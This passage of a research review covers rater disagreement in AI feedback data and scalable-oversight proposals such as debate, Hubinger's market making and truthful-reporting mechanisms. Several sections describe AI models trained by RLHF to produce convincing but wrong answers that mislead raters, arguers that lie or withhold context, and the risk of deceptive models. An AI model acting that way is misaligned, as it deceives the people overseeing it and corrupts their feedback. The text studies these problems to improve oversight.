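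Raters' backgrounds also affect their judgements. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Ten of the 13 traits had a statistically significant effect, but together the traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between them included. In a separate analysis, features of the prompts explained 27.3%. We can't tell from the ratings whether more educated people knew more about which prompts were dangerous or minded them less.

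### What specialists agree on

If ignorance caused most disagreement, specialists should agree with each other. How far they do depends on the question.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether answers from five AI models were correct, and they agreed on 80% to 89% of answers, depending on the model. Raw agreement can be misleading because raters can agree by chance. Only 13.6% of one model's answers were correct, and two physicians who each marked that share correct at random would agree 76% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa in this study was 0.61.

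Judging how serious a mistake is seems harder. In *IatroBench* (2026), two physicians scored the harm that AI answers could cause by leaving something out. They gave the same score to 69 of 100 answers, with a kappa of 0.33. But their scores were within one point on 98, so they rarely disagreed about whether an omission was minor or grave.

*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) found a similar contrast within one group of five experts. It measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the answers instead of the raters. For the average of all five experts, this was 0.94 for Western diagnoses and 0.75 for advice on how to use a treatment. Averages are more reliable than individual ratings, and the standard conversion gives estimates of about 0.76 and 0.37 for a single expert.

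Three psychiatrists agreed much less when they rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). They used the same instructions and scored each response for eight qualities on a five-point scale.

| Judgement | Specialists | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is this clinical answer correct? | Physicians | 80–89%, average kappa 0.61 |
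| How good is this diagnosis? | Five experts in Chinese medicine | Single-rater reliability about 0.76 |
| How good is this advice on using a treatment? | The same five experts | Single-rater reliability about 0.37 |
| How harmful is this omission? | Two physicians | 69%, kappa 0.33 |
| How good and safe is this reply about mental health? | Three psychiatrists | Reliability 0.09–0.30 |

The table gives only a rough order because the measures differ. Raters tend to agree more on questions with checkable answers than on questions about seriousness or the right way to treat someone.

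The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most, and least about ADHD. Their differences were also persistent, with gaps of up to 1.69 points. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that is 0 at chance, was −0.20 for one quality. If the ratings differed only by independent noise around one true value, alpha would be near or above zero. It can be clearly negative when some raters are always stricter than others.

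In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but incompatible approaches. One put safety first, another emphasised keeping the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to culture. Suppose a reply to a suicidal person does little except urge them to call a crisis line. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might give it 5, while one who worries that the person will stop talking might give it 2. The average of 3.5 matches neither view, and a buyer who hired two other psychiatrists might get a very different average. The study, with three participants, is too small to establish how common each approach is.

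Some of this disagreement may still be about facts. One reply might prevent more deaths than the other, but the effects would take months to appear and nobody is measuring them. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Specialists can therefore disagree because none of them knows the answer, in which case giving them more weight would not help much.

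### Missing information

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed a much larger set of judgements, from a medical test for AI models. For part of the test, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether an answer met a stated criterion, such as asking for more context when needed. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians said the criterion was met 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35% of cases.

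A separate group of physicians had marked which questions were uncertain and why. Judges disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out important context.

Suppose someone asks about the dose of a painkiller without giving the patient's age. One physician assumes the patient is an adult and approves the answer, while another worries that the patient is a child and rejects it. The two may have the same medical knowledge, like traders who disagree on a price because they are valuing different shares. A label buyer could settle this dispute by adding the patient's age, which costs less than hiring a better physician. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would probably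 remain after adding such missing details.

### Does noise average out?

Averaging works if raters have stable opinions and depart from them at random. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often have no stable opinion. They draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no view on and changed their answers when the wording changed.

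To test this on AI training data, the researchers looked for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice, using the PRISM ratings of chatbot answers and the PluriHarms ratings of prompts. Both scales run to 100, and the researchers called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
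| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile, because the median rater's share is almost three times the overall share. In an appendix with a far larger pool of 43,933 pairs, the overall share is 55%. Some of the inconsistency may also be reasonable. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompts were identical but the answers differed, so a rater could have had a good reason to prefer one.

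The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered just three of them equivalent. In another pair, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps about pupils, so a careful rater might well score them differently. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of raters gave scores more than 15 points apart. This is probably the study's best estimate of inconsistency, although it covers very few prompts.

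Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had scored exactly the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. They sorted the cases by likely explanation:

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from one person |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
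| Carelessness or confusion about the task | 4 (9%) | An answer that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person got 63 and 85 |

The researchers chose these cases because the scores differed, so the table doesn't show how often people change their minds. They also relied on their own judgement to explain the differences. They put all 18 cases involving greetings and thanks in the first row, mainly because they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another. Carelessness could explain some of these cases just as well, though the researchers say that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

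When a score for "Hello" moves from 10 to 100, a better-informed rater would not help, because there is almost nothing to know about the greeting, even though the change looks much like guessing by someone who lacks knowledge. The results also give more reason to doubt self-consistency checks, which assume that careful raters rarely change their minds. However, choosing between two answers is probably more stable than giving a score out of 100.

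Large changes in individual scores can cancel out across a group. In one pair of equivalent PluriHarms prompts, which asked how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points between the two wordings, but the average moved by only 1.1. In another pair, which asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% changed their score by more than 30 points, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. More raters would give a better estimate for the app prompts, but for the reactor prompts they would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely.

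### Are consistent raters better raters?

A buyer might respond by removing inconsistent raters. To see what effect that would have, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms rater. They grouped prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then divided the variation in a person's scores within each theme by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across unrelated prompts.

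The more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.19 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. Across all raters, the correlation between the inconsistency ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. If the less consistent raters had differed from the others only by random noise, the two halves would have had about the same average. Removing inconsistent raters therefore raises the average harm score as well as reducing noise.

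Nobody has shown that stricter is more accurate, because the prompts have no independently established level of harm. The ratio may also penalise raters who make finer distinctions. Suppose two people score the same five prompts about self-harm, which range from a medical question to an explicit request for methods:

| | Scores | Variance | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 85, 90, 95, 100, 100 | 34 | 0.04 |
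| Rater who uses the whole scale | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 800 | 0.89 |

The ratios assume that random sets of five scores from either person have an average variance of 900. Both people put the prompts in almost the same order, and neither contradicted themselves. The strict rater looks far more consistent because scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary. Dividing by each person's usual variation corrects for people who give high scores to everything, but not for those who give high scores to everything within a theme. This effect may explain some of the correlation between consistency and strictness.

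The researchers also simulated panels of five raters, which called a prompt harmful if a majority scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But in their appendix, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Together these make 28 reversals, or 18.7% of the prompts, so the published figure may combine both comparisons.

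Both percentages would probably be lower for ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline cases for PluriHarms, aiming to draw 64% of prompts from the middle three of 11 harm levels. A 13-point shift changes many more verdicts when average scores are near 50 than when they are near 10 or 90.

Ghafouri and colleagues also did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, so they leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better one.

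### Do raters make errors independently?

Testing directly whether raters' errors are independent is hard, because a researcher first has to know which labels are wrong. The studies of harm and mental health have no known correct labels, so they can show only that raters disagree systematically. This is a reason to doubt that their errors are independent.

The reactor prompts are one example, since the same change of wording moved many raters in the same direction. Raters' backgrounds are another. Jafari and colleagues describe DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement. Raters from the same group may therefore agree more often than their knowledge would explain, and methods that infer accuracy from agreement would then overestimate their accuracy.

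Missing information can also lead to shared errors. If two physicians both assume that the painkiller is for an adult, they will agree, but both will be wrong if the patient is a child. The disagreement rates in HealthBench don't include such cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which a panel of AI judges had a reliability of 0.47 for medical answers, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. They think the AI judges were probably more consistent, not better at medicine. A buyer who treated agreement as a measure of accuracy would wrongly conclude that the AI judges knew more.

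### Does one person reliably know more?

Some differences in knowledge are large, like the one between physicians and laypeople in Shekar and colleagues' experiment. Differences among trained people seem to depend much more on the case.

Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on clinical reasoning in which success on one case did not predict success on the next. In a study of 6,342 medical students, about 80% of the error variance came from individual test items. A physician's performance on a few gold questions would therefore be a poor predictor of how well they judge other medical questions.

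In HealthBench, the identity of the physician explained just 2.4% of the variation in judgements. This figure measures differences in how lenient physicians were, not how accurate, so it doesn't show whether they differed in knowledge. A careful physician and one who said "criterion met" on a random 77% of cases could look identical on this measure. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, which again shows that leniency mattered little.

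The same researchers found no sign that physicians disagreed less when judging cases in their own specialty. This test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged, which usually came from several fields.

Physicians can also disagree with themselves. No one in HealthBench judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas describe a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. In another study, different pathologists agreed on such biopsies 48% of the time, so much of the disagreement between them may come from each one's own uncertainty. A skilled pathologist who happened to receive many borderline cases could therefore fail a self-consistency check.

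In PluriHarms, differences between themes accounted for about 4.5 times as much of the variance in inconsistency as differences between people. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the inconsistency of 97 raters from age, sex, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and psychological measures, but no trait had a clear effect. The raters' ratios formed a continuous range, without separate groups of good and bad raters. A buyer could not have screened out the inconsistent raters with a questionnaire about their background.

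None of these traits measured expertise in the subjects of the prompts, so the result doesn't show that specialists would be equally inconsistent. It does suggest that a buyer who wants to use consistency should measure it separately for each subject, as with accuracy.

### Why filters for random errors miss real differences

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, traces disagreement to the material, the task and the raters. It also separates random from systematic variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind. Many filters treat all disagreement as random. They train a model on the labels, then remove or reverse the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

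Suppose 70 raters prefer short answers and 30 prefer long ones. A model trained on all their labels learns to favour short answers, so the labels from the 30 look like mistakes. Filtering out those labels makes the data look cleaner, but it also erases those raters' views. If the 30 are physicians who prefer longer answers because they contain a necessary warning, the filter also removes their knowledge that the warning is needed.

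Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, tested such a filter on simulated robots instead of language models. Raters had compared clips of robots moving, and the researchers used these labels to train new behaviour. They compared three methods:

- **The filter** uses a simple reward model, leaves out labels it does not trust and temporarily reverses the ones it finds least likely.
- **The single model** learns one way of judging a whole clip and does no filtering.
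- **PrefMoE** has four sub-models that can learn different criteria, and it mixes their scores according to the clip.

The researchers first reversed an additional 30% of the labels at random. The table gives average scores on six movement tasks, where higher is better. The last figure follows from their report that PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score.

| | Original labels from 100 raters | With 30% more labels reversed | Loss |
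|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 67.3 | 59.8 | 7.5 |
| Single model | 77.4 | 57.0 | 20.4 |
| PrefMoE | 84.3 | about 74 | about 10 |

The filter lost the least, as expected for errors that really were random. The researchers then raised the number of raters from 10 to 100 but kept the number of labels the same, which added more varied opinions but no artificial errors. With 10 raters, PrefMoE and the single model did about equally well. With 100, the single model's results worsened most, the filter's worsened notably, and PrefMoE's hardly changed.

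On a separate set of robot-arm tasks, the filter averaged a 62.5% success rate, compared with 62.7% for a simple model without it. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it removed labels for difficult cases instead of wrong labels. The filter did help on the movement tasks, where it beat the simple model by 6.6 points. Its overall gap to the other two methods also reflects its simpler design, which evaluates each moment of a clip separately.

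PrefMoE doesn't fully solve the problem either. Its mixture depends on the clip and not on the rater, so two people who disagree about the same clip still end up with one score. It also can't distinguish a minority with different values from one with better information.

### When expertise should count for more

How a buyer should respond to a real difference between raters depends on which of the three roles described earlier the raters have. According to Coyne, a rater's role affects how a developer should choose raters, check their work and combine their labels. The evidence role needs two rows, because facts about the world and facts about a community's opinions call for different raters.

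| Role of the raters | Whom to choose | Suitable checks | How to combine labels | More weight for experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' views | People who judge as the designers would | The designers' own labels, or agreement among raters | Usually one verdict | Only if the designers want to defer to experts |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Agreement among raters | Usually one verdict | Yes |
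| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Neither agreement nor the designers' labels | The share of people with each view | No |
| Authority to decide | A random or representative sample | Neither agreement nor the designers' labels | A fair procedure, perhaps majority rule | No |

The last column follows from Coyne's rules for choosing raters. Only the second row gives a clear reason to use log-odds weights, which assume that a label is evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on the rater's opinion. Agreement among raters is a suitable check for facts because people who know the truth should converge on it, unless they share a misconception.

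One question can involve several roles. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take. Pharmacists should judge whether the dose is correct, because that is a matter of fact. The company can decide whether the chatbot should sound formal or friendly, and raters who judge tone would extend the company's preferences. Members of a particular community should judge whether the answer would offend people in that community. Coyne would let the public decide political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on who won a disputed election. Who won is a factual question, but whether the chatbot should answer it is partly a question of legitimacy.

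Raters also need to know which role they have. Raters asked "Which best fits company policy?" should report the company's view, while raters asked "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" should provide evidence. OpenAI told the raters for InstructGPT to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying whose standard of harm to apply. Coyne suggests unclear instructions may explain part of the low agreement between raters. If so, some apparent differences in knowledge or values would disappear if everyone answered the same question.

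Even when the roles are separated, someone must decide how much accuracy, tone and offensiveness each matter, because a reward model usually has to combine them into a single score. Coyne points out that this decision must also be assigned to a role. Pharmacists' expertise justifies giving more weight to their judgments of the dose, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how much accuracy should count against kindness.

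### Where each assumption holds

| Assumption | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is truly better | Physicians agreed on 80–89% of judgements about whether clinical answers were correct | Errors were a cause of only 14–24% of disputes over chatbot answers, and psychiatrists applied incompatible standards | Factual questions with enough context |
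| Noise averages out | The average rating of the app prompts moved by 1.1 points despite large individual changes | The average for the reactor prompts moved by 14.9 points, and less consistent raters were 13 points more lenient | Clearly worded tasks on which people have stable opinions |
| Errors are independent | No direct evidence in these studies | Wording and demographic background move groups of raters in the same direction | Questions without a common misconception, judged separately by people with varied backgrounds |
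| Some people reliably know more | Laypeople accepted most of the AI answers that physicians had graded as inaccurate | Clinicians' success varied from case to case, and raters' inconsistency varied more by subject than by person | Comparing trained and untrained people within one subject |

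## What if the AI system knows more than every rater?

Expert raters can correct a model's mistakes only if they recognise them. When an AI system knows more than every rater, it is in the informed trader's position and the raters are in the market maker's. The raters' rewards play the role of the market maker's prices, and training makes highly rewarded answers more common.

### How approval can rise without accuracy

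Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and raters approve all of them. Raters also approve 80% of flawed answers that look convincing, but only 10% of plainly flawed ones. Training then turns most of the plainly flawed answers into flawed answers that look convincing.

| Share of all answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 50% |
| Flawed but convincing | 5% | 45% |
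| Plainly flawed | 45% | 5% |
| Approved by raters | 58.5% | 86.5% |

Raters used to approve 17% of flawed answers and now approve 73%. As a result, approval rises by 28 points, although the model gives no more good answers than before. The share of approved answers that are good falls from 85% to 58%. An approval now multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 1.4, down from 5.9.

A market maker whose customers became better informed would start losing money and could widen its spread in response. Raters lose nothing by approving a flawed answer, and a label buyer without an answer key sees only that the approval rate has risen, so the reward for an approval stays the same. RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model limits the damage, but it also limits real improvements.

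These raters do reward correctness to some extent. Turning a plainly flawed answer into a good one raises its chance of approval by 90 percentage points, compared with 70 for making it merely convincing. Training would favour the good answer if both changes were equally easy, but on a hard question a convincing answer may be much easier to find than a correct one.

### Does this happen in practice?

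*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect in two tasks with known answers. In one, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a small DeepSeek model wrote programs. For the passage task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

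People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
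| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more often than right, so their labels would have had a negative log-odds weight. Lack of effort doesn't explain this. Raters earned $3 for a correct judgement about a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

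The trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to find.

*Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious flaws in this experiment. The training software had cut the passages so short that about 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages. The software had also cut short about 35% of the programming prompts.

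The three researchers repeated the passage task with the general reward. They gave both models the full text, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human judgements or retest the other two settings, and they doubted that the flaws explained most of the effect on programs.

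In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues said that cutting long inputs was common in training software. They had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

In the original passage task, the model hadn't seen the passage, so it usually had to guess and then defend its guess. The result is better evidence that training can reward bluffing than that it teaches a knowledgeable model to deceive. In the corrected version, the reward model had the same text as the model it was judging. Neither version used a judge that couldn't check the answer to train a model that knew it.

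*When Your AIs Deceive You* describes how raters who see only part of what happened can give more positive feedback than the outcome deserves. *RLHS* (2026) tries to correct this by simulating what would happen later and asking for feedback in light of it. In experiments and human evaluations, this worked better than standard RLHF, and the improvement carried over to tests of truthfulness outside the training task. The simulation stands in for settlement, but it reveals only the consequences it predicts correctly.

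### Hubinger's market for arguments

A different approach is to have one AI system expose another's mistakes. In debate, two systems argue opposing positions and a person decides which is right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but that this benefit had not appeared in experiments where the gap was small or absent.

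Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) adapts debate so that one model acts as a market maker and another as a trader. To keep them apart from human traders, call them the forecaster and the arguer. For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows:

1. The forecaster predicts how probable a person will think "yes" is after hearing all the arguments.
2. The arguer writes something intended to move that prediction as far as possible.
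3. The forecaster reads the argument and predicts again.
4. The two models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prediction stops changing.
5. The person reads the arguments and gives a final estimate.
6. Training rewards the forecaster for predictions close to that estimate, and the arguer for how far each argument moved the prediction.

Developers then discard the arguer and use the forecaster to answer questions.

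Suppose the forecaster starts at 60% on the earlier question about lung reduction surgery. The arguer points out that the usual cause is a collapsed lung. The forecast falls to 10%, and the arguer earns 50 points. It then suggests that surgery might seal the leak, which raises the forecast to 25%. When it points out that this would be a different operation, the forecast returns to 10%. If nothing else moves the forecast, the person's final estimate should also be about 10%. After enough training, the forecaster should anticipate these arguments and answer 10% immediately.

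Hubinger derived this from a prediction market in which a trader can influence the event. If a share that pays $1 for "yes" costs 50 cents and the trader can raise the probability of "yes" to 80%, buying shares first gives an expected return of 60%. The trader could earn as much by betting on "no" and lowering the probability to 20%. A stable price therefore suggests that no available action would change the probability much. If the actions are arguments and the event is a person's verdict, a stable price predicts what that person would think after hearing every argument.

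Unlike Glosten and Milgrom's market maker, the forecaster posts a single price with no spread and deals with one trader whose aim it knows. There are no noise traders to conceal the arguer's information or to pay for it. The forecaster also learns from the content of an argument, not just the direction of an order. Hubinger's proposal therefore offers no way to weight raters of unequal expertise. Settlement also differs because the forecaster's score depends on the person's final opinion, which could be false.

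The arguer has to care only about the next forecast, a property Hubinger calls myopia. If it planned ahead, it could lower a forecast from 50% to 10% with a half-truth and then raise it to 90% with the correction. This would earn 120 points, compared with 40 for moving the forecast straight to 90%. Hubinger cites an earlier suggestion by Katja Grace to pay a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano had concluded that this scheme would fail because the liar could earn more by releasing information in tiny pieces.

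Hubinger proposes using the forecaster to check both models for signs of planning ahead. He argues that this should be easier than checking an ordinary debater, which has to plan within one debate but not across several, because an inspector would only have to detect whether a model plans ahead at all, not how far ahead.

To discourage lies, Hubinger would attach a saved copy of the arguer to each argument. The arguer could question this copy in a later round or inspect its internal workings. If the arguer exposed a lie, the forecast would move back and the arguer would earn a reward.

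### Objections to a settled opinion

The main worry is that a person may stop changing their mind while still being wrong. Hubinger accepted that a false argument could remain more convincing than a true one even after the person had heard every counterargument, and that debate has the same problem. One commenter imagined an opening argument so manipulative that the person stops reading. Questioning the arguer might expose a lie, but it would not help with a false claim that the arguer believes.

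Another objection is that the person has to do more work with the forecaster's method than in a debate. Suppose a person who can add only two numbers at a time wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, one side can claim a total for each half, and the other can pick the half it thinks is wrong. After about ten steps, they reach a claim that the person can check. With the forecaster and the arguer, the person has to work out the whole sum from the arguments, which would take roughly a thousand arguments.

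Hubinger replied that the arguer could quote the forecaster's predictions for each half of the list, so the person would only have to add the two together. If the forecaster learned short lists first, it could build up to long ones. The critic answered that the person would be trusting predictions they could not check, and that two wrong predictions could support each other. An arguer might defend 8 − 5 = 2 by quoting a prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and then defend that prediction by quoting 8 − 5 = 2. Hubinger's method avoids such circles when every question depends on simpler ones. That is true of sums, but it's hard to say what the simpler version of most medical or political questions would be.

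Training may also never converge. Suppose a person wants to know how many coins in a large set landed heads but can look at only one at a time, so they estimate the total by adding half the number of unseen coins to the heads they have seen. If the forecaster gives the correct total immediately, the arguer has nothing to gain by revealing coins. If the arguer reveals randomly chosen coins, each one changes the person's estimate by 0.5. The arguer therefore gets more reward when the forecaster has not learned to give the correct total immediately.

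Hubinger thought an arguer that exploits this was not myopic enough, because its choices would depend on how its own habits had shaped the forecaster's training. When the critic asked how to train an arguer that ignores this, Hubinger suggested ordinary reinforcement learning with tools for inspecting the models, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether this would work.

Some questions may also take too long to settle. A commenter gave the example of asking someone in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people have debated for centuries. A forecaster trained on questions that settle quickly might answer such a question in ways its developers never tested. Hubinger guessed that simply scaling up the methods of the time would produce a deceptive model.

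Debate researchers have since tried using probabilities in a related way, to stop a dishonest debater from forcing a draw with a long false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. In the version Buhl and colleagues describe, a "prover" splits a claim into smaller claims and an "estimator" gives each one a probability. The rewards are designed to make the dishonest tactic lose. The method gives no answer when small changes in the probabilities would alter the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues did not think debate could yet support a strong case that an AI system was safe.

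### A test with the same model in both roles

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version of Hubinger's idea. A model made a claim, gave its reasons and stated a probability. A second copy then wrote an argument to move that probability as far as possible, and the first copy judged the question again. The researchers repeated this for up to ten judgements, stopping sooner if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. They then compared the accuracy of the first and last judgements.

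They used 16 models from three families. The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and moral intuition and fairness (two parts of ETHICS). The table shows the average change in accuracy for each family, in percentage points.

| Dataset | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
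| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Individual results varied much more. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 20.1 points on the justice questions, and the largest Llama gained 17.0 on TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell by up to 3.5 points in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset. Mid-sized models tended to gain the most. Gho and colleagues suggest that the smallest models reasoned too poorly to use the arguments, while the largest had less room to improve.

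They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own starting point. Comparing the result with the first judgement doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the arguments and how much from giving the model several more attempts. The stopping rule is also fairly loose, since probabilities of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60 would count as settled even though the answer had changed.

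For oversight, the most important limitation is that the same model was both arguer and forecaster. The arguer had no knowledge that the forecaster lacked, so the experiment tested whether criticism helps a model use its own knowledge, not whether a weaker judge can learn the truth from a stronger system. The researchers also didn't train the model in either role with Hubinger's rewards or ask a person for the final verdict. Gho and colleagues note that they assumed good faith in both roles and did not explore deliberate deception.

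### Paying for information after the corrections

Hubinger's scheme rewards the arguer for any change in the forecast, whether or not the change is an improvement. The April 2026 mechanism by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh rewards improvements instead, and it works for any decision as well as forecasts.

A problem arises when an evaluator rates information on the spot. Suppose a patient thinks a treatment has a 10% chance of working. An AI system knows an encouraging fact that would raise this estimate to 40%, and context that would bring it back down to 20%. If the patient hears only the encouraging fact, their forecast seems to improve by 0.31 in expected logarithmic score. If they hear both, the improvement is only 0.04. A system rewarded for the apparent improvement would leave out the context, even though everything it said was true.

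The proposed remedy delays payment until other copies of the same system have had a chance to respond:

1. One copy gives some information, and the person notes what they would now decide.
2. Another copy adds to it or corrects it, and the person notes the new decision.
3. Further copies do the same until one expects to gain nothing by speaking.
4. The person uses everything they have heard to estimate how much each change of decision helped, and pays each copy that amount minus the cost of its information.

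In the medical example, the person's final forecast is 20%. Judged by that forecast, the copy that gave only the encouraging fact made the person's estimate worse by moving it from 10% to 40%, so it loses 0.05. The copy that supplied the context moved the estimate from 40% to 20% and earns 0.09. The first copy would have earned 0.04 if it had given both pieces of information, so it does better by including the context.

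Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that in equilibrium the first copy chooses information that no later copy can profitably add to or correct, and the others stay silent. If several choices meet this condition, the first copy picks the one that seems most valuable to the person when they hear it. The number of copies must have no fixed limit, because a fixed group could collude to maximise its total reward. The possibility that another copy will expose them should prevent this.

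The mechanism can still suppress the truth when it is expensive to defend. Suppose the encouraging fact is correct, but an objection that is easy to make seems to refute it, and answering that objection would require a study costing far more than the decision is worth. The first copy expects the objection, and nobody would pay for the study, so it never mentions the fact. The researchers hope to prove that the resulting loss can't exceed some measure of the cost of defending the right answer, but they have not done so.

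The paper's proof also assumes that the person updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and starts with the same prior beliefs as the AI system. A layperson who trusts fluent answers too much doesn't meet this assumption. The paper includes no experiment that uses the mechanism to train an AI model.

It does include a working server for a related scheme for buying existing information. A buyer can't judge information without seeing it, and after seeing it has no reason to pay. The buyer therefore sends an AI model to inspect the offers and report only what it buys. The model can also buy information about the offers, such as a fact-check of a seller's claim, and keeps what it learns for the final decision. For example, someone who hears that raw beans are toxic might avoid beans altogether unless they also learn that boiling removes the toxins.

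### A weak predictor instead of a weak judge

The peer prediction methods described earlier pay people for reports that help to predict other people's reports. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen apply the idea to AI models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate and possibly much weaker model, the predictor, estimates how probable each answer is. A model's score is the sum, over the answers it helps to predict, of

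ln P(other answer, given this model's answer) − ln P(other answer)

If seeing one model's answer raises the predictor's probability for another model's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the first model earns ln 2.5, or 0.92. If the probability falls to 0.1, the first model loses 0.69. The predictor doesn't need to know which answer is right. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who gets it wrong is less likely to guess the correct solution. An informative answer should therefore help predict the other answers more than a deceptive or empty one would.

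Under the basic guarantee, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The guarantee requires all the models and predictors to share the same prior beliefs about which answers the others will give, but models trained on different data may not share them.

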